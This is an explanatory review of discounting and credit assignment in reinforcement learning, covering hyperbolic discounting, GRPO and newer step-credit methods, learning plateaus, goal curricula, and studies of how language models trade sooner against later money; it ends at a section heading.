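The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is stronger than its argument. Many deep reinforcement learning agents train in episodes that begin from a known set of starting states. Dewanto and Gallagher write down the objective that discounted policy-gradient methods use in this setting, which is the expected discounted return from those starting states. This objective assigns each policy a single number, so a best policy exists. Naik and colleagues accept this for episodic tasks, but they argue that in continuing tasks the starting states shouldn't be given this weight. Their objection is to the choice of objective, and it is strongest for agents that run for a long time after they start.

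Discounting also has practical advantages. Dewanto and Gallagher list several, though they favour average reward in many settings. When an algorithm repeatedly updates a table of value estimates, discounting guarantees that each full round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Without discounting, the same basic procedure may never converge. A lower γ also makes the updates less noisy. In tasks where rewards are rare, it can improve the final policy, because the gain from better estimates may outweigh the loss from a shorter horizon.

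Average reward is also unaffected by rewards that occur only a limited number of times. Suppose two routes lead to the same endless loop and one passes a prize of 100 points. Over an unlimited run, the prize adds nothing to the average, so the routes tie. An agent with a high enough discount factor would choose the route with the prize.

Schneckenreither tries to combine the two approaches. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between a loop that gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and one that gives 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1 point per step, but the first gives its reward sooner. At γ = 0.99, a standard agent values the two actions at 100.502 and 100.482. Almost all of each value is the average reward multiplied by the horizon, which is the same for both, so a small error in either estimate could reverse the choice. His algorithm learns the average reward separately and subtracts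 it. If two actions are still nearly equal in value, it compares them again using a lower discount factor. At γ = 0.8, the adjusted values are 0.555 and 0.145, which are much easier to tell apart.

The algorithm found the best policy in all three problems he tried, while standard discounted learning did not. The problems were deliberately small, so the result is better evidence for his diagnosis than for using the method on large networks.

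### Discounting as risk

In some tasks, γ describes a real feature of the environment, such as inflation reducing the value of money or the chance that someone may shut down a robot before it finishes its work. If the run has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, the agent survives t steps with probability γᵗ. The undiscounted sum of the rewards it collects then equals, on average, the discounted return. The agent survives for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. A single reward has the same expected value whether the risk is that the whole run ends or that only that reward vanishes.

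This interpretation assumes that the risk is the same in every state and for every action. If one route runs along a cliff edge and another doesn't, a single γ can't match the risk of both.

It also assumes that the agent knows the risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on a result by Peter Sozou about what happens when it doesn't. Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate, defined so that a reward survives for time t with probability e^(−λt). When λ is small, it is roughly the chance of losing the reward in each step. A known λ gives ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). Now suppose the agent is unsure of λ, and its belief follows an exponential distribution with mean k:

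p(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)

This belief makes low hazards more likely than high ones. To find the weight of a reward at delay t, the agent averages the survival probability over all possible values of λ:

weight = ∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is called hyperbolic discounting. It falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because a reward that lasts a long time is probably one that was never at much risk. Fedus and colleagues cite a large number of experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted in roughly this way, although some researchers dispute how well the formula fits.

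### Changing one's mind

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference when both rewards move further away. With k = 1, the agent prefers 10 points after 1 step to 15 points after 3:

10/(1 + 1) = 5, and 15/(1 + 3) = 3.75

If both come ten steps later, it prefers the 15 points:

10/(1 + 11) = 0.83, and 15/(1 + 13) = 1.07

An agent with a fixed γ can't do this. In both cases it compares 10 with 15γ², so it takes the 15 points if γ is above 0.816 and the 10 points if γ is below.

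Suppose the hyperbolic agent sets out for the 15 points while the smaller reward is still 11 steps away. If it recalculates both values with the same formula at every step, it will value the two rewards equally when the smaller one is 3 steps away. After that, it will switch to the smaller reward and take the 10 points.

Uncertainty about risk explains the first pair of preferences but doesn't justify abandoning the plan. An agent that has survived for ten steps should lower its estimate of the hazard from 1 to 1/11, because the expected hazard after surviving for time t is k/(1 + kt). With this estimate, the 10 points one step away are worth 10 × 11/12, or 9.2, and the 15 points three steps away are worth 15 × 11/14, or 11.8, so the agent should stick to its plan. It should return to its original formula only if the risk has started afresh, for example because a different stranger is now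 making the offer.

### Agents that discount in other ways

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning rely on a fixed γ because it lets them calculate the value of one state from the value of the next. To discount hyperbolically, the agent uses one network to learn values for many discount factors at once, then averages them. The plain average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic discount for k = 1, so a plain average of the learned values approximates hyperbolic discounting in that case. Other values of k need a weighted average.

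The first test of the method used a simple task called Pathworld, in which the agent picks one of several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and has i points at the end. In each test episode, the agent faces a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single discount factor had an error of 0.566.

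Better estimates don't always lead to better choices, though. An agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path despite its less accurate estimates. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on a correct assumption about risk. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

On Atari video games, hyperbolic discounting itself seems to have made little difference. The hyperbolic agent improved on Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of 19 games, but a version that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to learning about several horizons at once, which probably helps the network represent the game more usefully.

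Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that this agent's policy is static, meaning that the agent does the same thing in a given state however much time has passed. The agent therefore can't lower its estimate of the risk as it survives. Their method makes the policy depend on elapsed time as well as the state, and works with any discount function that meets certain mathematical conditions. It needs a model of how the environment behaves. They tested it on two simulated problems.

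They also prove that basic hyperbolic discounting can't rank some policies over an endless run. The weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so every policy that earns at least some fixed positive reward at every moment has an infinite return, and all such policies tie. Raising the weight 1/(1 + kt) to a power greater than 1 avoids this as long as rewards are bounded.

A designer can also give later rewards more weight than immediate ones. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, use a maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a decoy reward of 0.9 in another. If nothing else differs, an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses the decoy whenever the better reward is at least 11 steps further away. Their alternative weights rise to a peak and then decline. In the simplest case, with both discount factors set to 0.99, the weight at delay t is (t + 1) × 0.99ᵗ, so a reward about 99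 steps away counts 37 times as much as an immediate one.

Jarboui and Akakzia report that agents with such weights solved hard mazes and learned simulated robotics tasks from less experience. But the best policy under these weights generally changes over time. An agent that restarted the weights at every step could put off collecting a reward forever, because waiting one more step would always make the reward look more valuable.

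### Where the episode ends

In an episodic task, when the episode ends can affect the agent's choice more than γ does. With γ = 1, the agent gives full weight to every reward within the episode and ignores any that come after it. In the one-off choice above, this agent waits for the 3 points if the episode lasts at least ten steps, and takes the 1 point if it lasts nine.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe two ways to model the end of an episode: as a final state in which nothing more happens, or as a reset that takes one step, gives no reward and starts a new episode. Suppose an agent can collect either 1 point after one step or 3 points after ten, and collecting either reward ends the episode. In the model with a final state, an undiscounted agent should take the 3 points. In the reset model, an agent that maximises average reward should take the 1 point, because it then gets 1 point every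 two steps instead of 3 points every eleven. The choices within an episode are the same in both models, but the best one depends on whether waiting longer delays later rewards.

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 used no discounting within an answer. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares an answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question and applies the result equally to every token. Implementations of PPO for language models also commonly set γ to 1. The reason is that discounting would give early tokens in a long answer almost no credit. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 2,000-token answer would get about two billionths of the credit that the last one gets. Companies rarely publish the settings for their leading models, so it is unclear how common this practice is in 2026.

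Setting the discount factor γ to 1 removes the pressure that discounting creates to finish quickly. A correct answer earns as much after 10,000 tokens as after 100, unless the designers penalise length or the model reaches a token limit. Training still gives no weight to rewards after the episode ends, so this setting doesn't train the model to work for rewards in the distant future.

Engineers can change which rewards an agent works for by moving the boundaries between episodes. Suppose an agent can write notes that lower its score on the current task by 1 point and raise its score on each of the next four tasks by 0.5. Training discourages the notes if each task is its own episode, but encourages them if all five tasks form one episode with γ = 1, because the notes then add 1 point overall. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method shortens the horizon instead. Apart from its use of an overseer's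 judgement, it is like setting γ to 0 between the steps of a task.

### The objective's discount factor and the agent's patience

The discount factor is part of the training objective, and the trained policy may not have a matching time preference. The two did match in Wispinski and colleagues' foragers, which stayed too long in their patches by about the amount that their discount factors predicted. But in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, some agents with a discount factor of zero still learned to give up reward now for more on the next step.

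It is also hard to infer an agent's discount factor from its choices. If an agent maximises its discounted return, waiting for the 3 points in the one-off choice shows only that its γ is above 0.885. Taking the 1 point when it can start again each time is compatible with every γ. To narrow the range, an experimenter needs choices near the crossover, with several delays. Schultheis and colleagues developed a method that infers the discount function from behaviour, but it assumes that the agent chooses well by its own standard.

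For a language model, the two kinds of time are measured in different units. Delay in training is measured in tokens or steps, while a question about $50 today or $100 in a year describes a year's delay in a few words. A model trained without discounting (γ = 1) could still choose the $50, perhaps because people in its training text often do, or because graders preferred that answer.

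## Why does training neglect rewards that come late, rarely or never?

An agent can ignore a late reward even when its discount factor gives that reward plenty of weight, because the agent still has to learn which of its actions led to the reward. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as the delay grows, and the agent can't begin to solve it until it has received the reward at least once.

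### Passing credit back one step at a time

Many algorithms use temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each situation, and after every step it moves that estimate part of the way towards

reward just received + γ × estimate for the next situation

The agent can learn before an episode ends, but information about a late reward moves back only one step per episode. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and gets a reward on the tenth step. The first walk changes only the estimated value of the tenth step. The second walk also changes the estimate for the ninth, and the estimate for the first step stays at zero until the tenth walk. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tenth walk raises that estimate to only one ten-billionth of its correct value.

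If an action's reward arrives on the kth step, the fraction of its correct value that the estimate has reached after n walks equals the chance of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. For a reward on the tenth step, the estimate reaches 2.5% of the correct value after 50 walks and 55% after 100.

This can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent can have 1 point after one step or 3 points after ten, as in the earlier one-off choice, and γ is 0.99. Waiting is worth 2.74 points, so the agent should wait. But after trying each option 50 times, it values the quick reward at 0.99 and the late one at 0.07. It must complete the ten-step wait about 87 times before it values waiting more. An agent that mostly picks the option with the higher estimate will take a long time to complete that many waits, and may never do so if it explores less and less.

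Agents need more episodes to learn about rewards that come later. An estimate reaches half its correct value after about 100 walks if the reward is ten steps away, and after about 1,000 if it is 100 steps away. These figures assume a separate estimate for every step. A neural network shares parameters between similar situations, which can speed up learning, but errors in its estimates for later steps also affect its estimates for earlier ones. Algorithms can pass credit back several steps at once, but this makes the updates noisier.

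### Crediting the whole episode

An agent can also wait until the episode ends and credit each action with all the reward that followed it, as the simplest form of REINFORCE does. A single success then affects the first action immediately, however long the delay. But that total reward also reflects everything else that happened in the episode.

Suppose an early action adds 1 point to the total, while each of n other steps adds or subtracts 1 point at random. An agent that takes the action in half of N episodes can compare the average totals with and without it. The typical error in that comparison is 2√(n/N). For the 1-point effect to be twice as large as the error, the agent needs 16n episodes, which is 160 for ten other steps and 16,000 for 1,000. The effect is therefore much harder to detect in longer episodes, even though the action is worth just as much.

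For language-model agents, the noise comes from later decisions that can ruin a good start or rescue a bad one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the only reward is a score at the end, a wrong command on the third turn gets the same blame as each of the dozens of correct commands after it.

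Some algorithms, including PPO, reduce the noise with a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward at each point. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that critics use a lot of memory, make training unstable and give biased estimates when tasks are long and rewards are rare. In the results they list for a set of household tasks, PPO with a critic did much worse than a critic-free method with a small model but slightly better with a larger one.

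### Comparing eight attempts at the same task

The critic-free method was GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. It gives each attempt at a task an advantage relative to its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training favours attempts with a positive advantage, meaning those that score above their group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal.

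If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance of solving the task | Groups that give a learning signal |
|---|---|
| 0 (impossible) | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same overall weight, because the squared advantages always add up to eight. A task's share of the learning signal therefore depends on how often its groups are mixed. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of attempts at three tasks, which it solves 50% of the time, 1% of the time and never. About 93% of the mixed groups come from the first task and 7% from the second. The impossible task uses a third of the attempts but adds nothing to the learning signal.

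Larger groups don't solve this problem. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing a success, but the same 64 attempts split into eight groups of eight are just as likely to include one. The model needs more attempts, or a way to get better at the task before training starts. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% makes mixed groups of eight about seven times as common, so the signal grows quickly once the model improves.

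Training on an impossible task doesn't teach a model to give up if every attempt scores zero. An attempt that stops after 10 tokens scores the same as one that continues for 10,000, so training favours neither. Training can favour one over the other if the grader penalises length, rewards the model for reporting that it can't do the task, or gives failed attempts different partial marks. Partial marks push the model towards whatever earns them, even if the task is impossible.

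### Finding the steps that mattered

GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, so it makes useless steps in a successful attempt more likely and useful steps in a failed one less likely. Tan and colleagues point out that GRPO also compares the result with the average from the start of the task, even for later steps. Suppose an agent shopping online succeeds 25% of the time from the start but 90% once it has opened the right product page. Finding the page should get most of the credit for a success, but GRPO gives just as much to every click after it.

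Several methods from 2026 try to separate useful actions from useless ones. They were tested on ALFWorld and WebShop, two sets of simulated tasks that give a reward only at the end. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction.

HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues developed, uses hindsight. It is based on the ratio

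probability of the action, given that the attempt succeeded / probability of the action beforehand

If the model takes an action 20% of the time overall but 60% of the time in successful attempts, the ratio is 3 and the action should get extra credit. A routine action that is just as common in successful attempts as it is overall has a ratio of 1. HCAPO estimates the numerator, the action's frequency in successful attempts, by adding the successful outcome to the model's input and calculating the probability the model then assigns to each action it took.

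The ratio's denominator is a weak point because HCAPO replaces each action's earlier probability with the average hindsight probability over the whole attempt. Suppose that average is 0.66. A routine action with a probability of 0.99 both originally and in hindsight gets a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1, while an important action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 gets 0.76 instead of 5. HCAPO reduces the harm by limiting extreme ratios and not penalising actions in successful attempts for low ratios, but it may still give extra credit to routine actions.

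HCAPO did much better than GRPO and about as well as GiGPO, an earlier method that compares different actions taken from the same situation. On WebShop, HCAPO's attempts also shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. With the larger model, HCAPO reportedly beat GiGPO in question answering by 48.3% to 47.2%, but this lead seems to be an arithmetic error, because HCAPO's seven published scores average 47.3%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's reasoning ability, and that adding the outcome to the input creates text unlike what the model normally sees.

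Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the need to run the model again. If an action always has the same result in a given situation, Bayes' rule turns the hindsight ratio into

chance of success after the action / chance of success before it

The method combines eight attempts into one graph, merges identical situations and estimates the chance of success from each. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time from the kitchen doorway and 75% of the time once it holds the right mug. Picking up the mug triples the chance of success, so that step has a ratio of 3. An attempt that picks up the mug and later fails can still get credit for that step, as long as another attempt succeeded from the same situation.

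This method requires different attempts to pass through exactly the same situation. If only one attempt reaches a situation, the action taken there gets no credit of its own. That may be a serious limitation on the open web or in a large codebase, where two attempts seldom reach identical situations.

An experiment in *GraphHCA* shows how training can neglect a late reward even when the objective counts final success without discounting. The method's graph calculation scores situations using a separate discount, which favours shorter routes. Lowering this discount from 0.95 to 0.55 gave every situation eight or more steps from the goal the same minimum score, so actions that brought the agent closer from beyond that distance earned no credit for the progress. Success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.7%, although the size of the drop is uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

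Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use the text that the environment returns after each action. Their method, EFCA, combines evidence over three timescales:

- The immediate response raises or lowers an action's credit. "You pick up" counts in its favour and "Nothing happens" counts against it.
- A run of recent steps with no sign of progress lowers the credit further.
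- The final outcome supplies the reward that these signals then scale up or down.

Success on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 91.4% without the immediate signal, and to 91.0% without the recent history. The method needs a list of good and bad responses for each environment, and a response can look good even when the action was useless, as when opening the wrong cupboard produces "You open".

The table gives success rates for the larger of the two language models that all three papers used, which has 7 billion parameters:

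| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | New method | Best rival | WebShop: GRPO | New method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 94.1% | 75.4% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| EFCA | 83.3% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 80.3% |

All three methods beat GRPO by a wide margin on ALFWorld, which is good evidence that crediting individual steps helps there. The evidence for choosing one of them over another is much weaker. GRPO's ALFWorld score varies by almost 10 points between the papers, while none of the new methods beats its best rival by more than 3 points. The EFCA paper also lists identical results at both model sizes for HGPO, one of the methods EFCA builds on, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. Zhang, who collected 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, deliberately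 doesn't rank them across papers.

Zhang also proves that a record of an agent's text, actions and outcomes may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden coin determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the agent always succeeds. The records would look the same whether action A would have worked every time and action B only half the time, or the other way round. To find out which is true, an experimenter would have to restore the exact situation before the action and try the alternative.

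These methods help with rewards that come late but not with rewards that the agent never gets. Even with perfect records, they can't learn from eight attempts that all fail and score zero. HCAPO and EFCA multiply the reward by a credit weight, so the result is zero whatever the weight. GraphHCA gives every situation the same estimated chance of success, so no action appears to improve it.

### When one source crowds out the others

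An agent that learns from its own attempts determines the data it learns from next. Success at one source of reward produces more useful data about that source, which can hold back learning about the others. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed this problem with an agent that faces one of two situations at a time, each with a different correct action.

The agent has some parameters for each situation and one that they share. Changing the shared parameter makes the same action more likely in both situations, which helps in one and hurts in the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation, and let u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). If the agent learns with REINFORCE in very small steps, then

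dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. The term 2u₁² is what the agent learns from the first situation, and u₁u₂ is the interference from the second. Learning is slow when J₁ is close to 0, because the agent rarely gets a reward to learn from.

Suppose J₁ is 10% and J₂ is 50%. J₂ rises at a rate of 0.10, while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.006. The agent gets worse in the first situation even though it keeps practising there and every success earns a reward. J₁ drops to about 8% before it starts to recover. Even without interference, the agent would learn less than a tenth as fast at that level as at 50%, and at 1% it would learn more than 600 times more slowly than at 50%.

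This produces a plateau, in which total reward barely rises even though the agent still has a lot to learn. Schaul and colleagues found that plateaus require both interference between the sources and a learning rate that depends on how well the agent already performs. In their simulations, the plateaus disappeared when they trained separate networks, used data from random actions, or told the agent the correct action each time. With eight situations, the agent often learned the later ones one at a time, and the time needed to escape each plateau grew exponentially.

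The mathematical analysis applies to a small, artificial task, and Schaul and colleagues only suggest that the same process might explain plateaus in Atari games. Practising one skill can also help with another, in which case sharing parameters speeds up learning.

Group-based training of language models appears to meet the second condition, because a task the model never solves gives no signal. It is less clear whether this training also causes enough interference to stall learning. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to play the puzzle game Sokoban from images, all four of their methods stayed at about 20% success for the first twenty updates. Ray interference could have caused this plateau, or the model may have had too few successes to learn from. None of the three credit-assignment papers tested for interference. A direct test would be to train a separate network on each kind of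 task with the same data and check whether the plateaus disappear.

### Choosing what to practise

One way to avoid wasting practice is to let the learner choose its own goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, describe three common approaches. A learner can choose goals of intermediate difficulty, goals that are new or uncertain, or goals on which its success rate is changing. The last of these is learning progress:

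learning progress = success rate now − success rate some time ago

Learners generally have to use past progress as a guide to future progress, which they can't measure. Many also ignore the sign, so that they return to goals they are forgetting. The three approaches treat the same goals differently:

| Goal | By difficulty | By novelty | By learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | Avoids | Avoids once familiar | Avoids |
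| Improves with practice | Practises | Practises while new | Practises |
| Impossible | Avoids | Practises while new | Avoids |
| Succeeds at random half the time | Keeps practising | Practises while it looks new | Mostly avoids |

A learner that chooses goals by difficulty can waste practice on goals where success is random. Suppose one goal is to make a coin land heads. The learner succeeds half the time, so the goal seems to be the right difficulty, but practice won't improve its results. A learner that chooses by novelty has a similar problem with a screen of random static, because every image is new to it.

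Group-based training has the same weakness as choosing by difficulty. If faulty tests pass half of a model's programs at random, 99% of groups of eight will contain both successes and failures. Training will then change the model in response to luck, and although these changes cancel out on average, they add noise and use up attempts.

Learning progress handles random success better, though not perfectly. The true success rate at a coin toss never changes, but estimates from a few attempts vary by chance. If a learner compares its last 20 attempts with the 20 before them, its success rate will appear to change by about 13 percentage points on average. Comparing sets of 100 attempts reduces this to about 6 points, but the learner then takes longer to notice real progress. An impossible goal doesn't have this problem, because its success rate is always zero.

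CURIOUS, a 2019 system for a simulated robot arm, used learning progress to choose between types of goal. Its designers added distracting goals that the arm could not achieve, and the system still learned the achievable ones. People had to sort the goals into types in advance, which is manageable with a handful of types but much harder with thousands of goals written in ordinary language.

### A learner that predicts its own progress

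Gaven and colleagues designed MAGELLAN to work without this sorting. They trained a small language model, with 248 million parameters, in a text world called Little-Zoo. The agent moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. It can grow plants and animals if the right things are present, but it cannot grow a lion if there is no water, because it must first obtain plants, which requires water.

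There are about 20 million possible goals, each a combination of an instruction and a set of objects. The main experiment used a sample of 25,000 with the same proportions:

- 80% were impossible
- 16% involved picking something up
- 3.2% involved growing a plant
- 0.7% involved growing a plant-eating animal
- 0.1% involved growing a meat-eating animal

A learner that chose goals uniformly at random would spend about 400,000 of its 500,000 practice episodes on impossible goals and only about 500 on meat-eaters.

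MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at each goal. It compares the current prediction with one from an earlier version of the predictor, and takes the size of the difference as learning progress. The agent practices more on goals with more predicted progress. Because the predictor is a language model, it can learn that success at similar goals tends to improve together, so success at growing one plant changes its predictions for others.

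The researchers trained agents with three other ways of choosing goals. One chose at random. Another tracked learning progress on each goal using only the agent's attempts at that goal. The last tracked progress on expert-defined groups of goals, with all the impossible goals in their own group. The researchers ruled out testing the agent repeatedly on every goal because a single round would have taken at least 25,000 extra episodes.

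Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. Tracking each goal separately did worse, which makes sense because 500,000 episodes allow an average of only 20 attempts per goal. Learning was faster with expert groups than with MAGELLAN. MAGELLAN explored by choosing individual goals, whereas a learner that explores by choosing a group at random can quickly find out that the impossible group isn't worth practising.

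MAGELLAN also made useful predictions about goals it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for the expert groups. It was least accurate on goals that involved growing meat-eaters, with an error of 0.30, and misclassified some of these goals as impossible.

These results show that learning progress can direct practice away from impossible goals even when most goals are impossible. They don't show that it works better than choosing by difficulty or novelty, because the experiments didn't include either. Little-Zoo is deterministic, so the experiments didn't test whether random success would mislead MAGELLAN. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying the findings to real-world learning, because the model was small and the environment was controlled.

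Schaul and colleagues warn that giving more practice to whatever has recently improved can also worsen ray interference, in which one source crowds out the others. A goal the agent can't achieve yet shows no progress, just like one it can never achieve, so an agent that relied entirely on learning progress would practise neither.

MAGELLAN avoids this by choosing some goals at random, starting at 100% and falling to 20%. But most of the random choices are impossible goals, and at 20% they pick a meat-eater goal only about once in 5,000 episodes. In one test, the researchers replaced all the goals when the agent had mastered the easier categories and was making no progress on the rest. MAGELLAN's predictions gave it no advantage at that point, and the learner with expert groups was quicker to find new goals to work on.

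## How do language-model agents choose between sooner, later and uncertain rewards?

Researchers can describe a choice between rewards to a language model in words, which they can't do with a pigeon or a foraging agent, so many tests of how these models treat time and risk are questions about money. In other tests, the model acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action. The model's training is over in both kinds of test, so it can learn only from the text in its context window.

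### From choices to a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between $1,000 now and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after 1 to 60 months. They turned the answers into a discount curve in four steps:

1. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to how often the model took the later sum as that sum grew.
2. They found the sum at which the curve crossed 50%, where the model was indifferent.
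3. They divided $1,000 by that sum to get the weight of a reward at that delay.
4. They compared the weights across all delays with an exponential and a hyperbolic curve.

The method needs long delays to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year, so that a reward delayed by a year keeps 80% of its value. With a five-year delay, the amount equivalent to $1,000 now should be about $3,050 if the model discounts exponentially, but only $2,250 if it discounts hyperbolically.

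GPT-4o's answers were close to a hyperbolic curve and far from an exponential one, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values a reward five years away at less than 2% of an immediate one, while an exponential discounter at 5% a year values it at 78%. The main analysis also excluded any model whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the result is weak evidence of how common such curves are.

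### Implied interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, summarised each model's patience as an annual interest rate. They asked 16 commercial models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 right away and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They used 240 different later sums and asked each model about each one 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

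For each delay, a chooser with a fixed interest rate would switch to the later sum at one exact amount. The researchers compared each model's answers with the switching amounts predicted by every rate from 0% to 20% and chose the rate that fit best. They scored the fit on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an implied annual discount rate of 11.4% and a reliability of 0.80, compared with 6.8% and 0.91 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The older model therefore treated $100 now as equal to about $112 in a year, and the newer one treated it as equal to about $107. Newer models were not consistently more patient. The rate rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The other 12 models had rates between 3.8% and 7.5%. Reliability tended to be higher in more recently released models.

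When the prompt specified an interest rate, the models followed it at least 94% of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain much of the difference between models. But most of the rates implied by the models' choices look like ordinary returns on savings, which a sensible adviser might also use. If a user can save and borrow at 5%, the adviser should recommend the later sum whenever waiting for it earns more than 5%, however impatient the user is. A model's implied rate may reflect the financial writing in its training data more than any patience of its own.

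Giving the user one of 36 different names had no significant effect on the rates, but this is a small change to the prompt, and Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates would carry over to other contexts.

### When the delay doesn't seem to matter

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, got much less orderly answers from open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated how each model's choices depended on the delay and on the premium, which is how much larger the later sum was in percentage terms:

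chance of choosing later = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If a model discounts the future, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B, longer delays required smaller premiums, and most of the other models showed no sensible pattern either. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first, but it discounted only weakly over short delays.

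The smaller models may be worse at this task, but the questions also differed. A typical choice in *Sparks of Rationality* was $20 today or $25 in two weeks, a 25% return. A model with an interest rate of 7% a year should wait in almost all of these choices, so few of them would help locate the point where it switches between the earlier and later sums. Fish and colleagues raised the one-month sum in steps of 10 cents, which lets their test measure mild discounting. The *Sparks of Rationality* test is better at detecting steep discounting or erratic answers.

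Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-item questionnaire designed for people and found that language models discounted delayed rewards three to eight times less steeply than people did. The models' hyperbolic discount rates, k, were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, the models valued $100 now about as much as $130 to $180 in six months. The rates that Fish and colleagues measured imply only $102 to $106.

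| Study | Models | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o and others | $1,000 now or $500–$30,000 in 1–60 months | GPT-4o close to hyperbolic |
| Fish and colleagues | 16 commercial models | For a user: $100 now or slightly more later | 3.8–11.4% a year |
| Tak and colleagues | Open models, 4–70 billion parameters | Small sums, mostly with large premiums for short waits | Usually no sensible pattern |
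| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Models including 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones | 27-item questionnaire for people | Less steep than people |

These studies used different models and questions, so their results don't directly contradict one another, but they also give no single figure for how patient language models are. Even within the questionnaire, writing out its reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

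### A deadline makes one answer wrong

There is no correct discount rate for a model, but a reward that arrives after a deadline can't help meet it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested models on this with 960 questions about whether to take $20,000 from an investment in six months or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment would arrive in time.

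When the later payment would arrive after a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose it about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the later payment, so the even split did not come from weighing two close options. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. A stable preference between sooner and later money is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about when the money arrives.

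Of the 29 other models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models apparently did so by using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines.

### Changing the preference from inside

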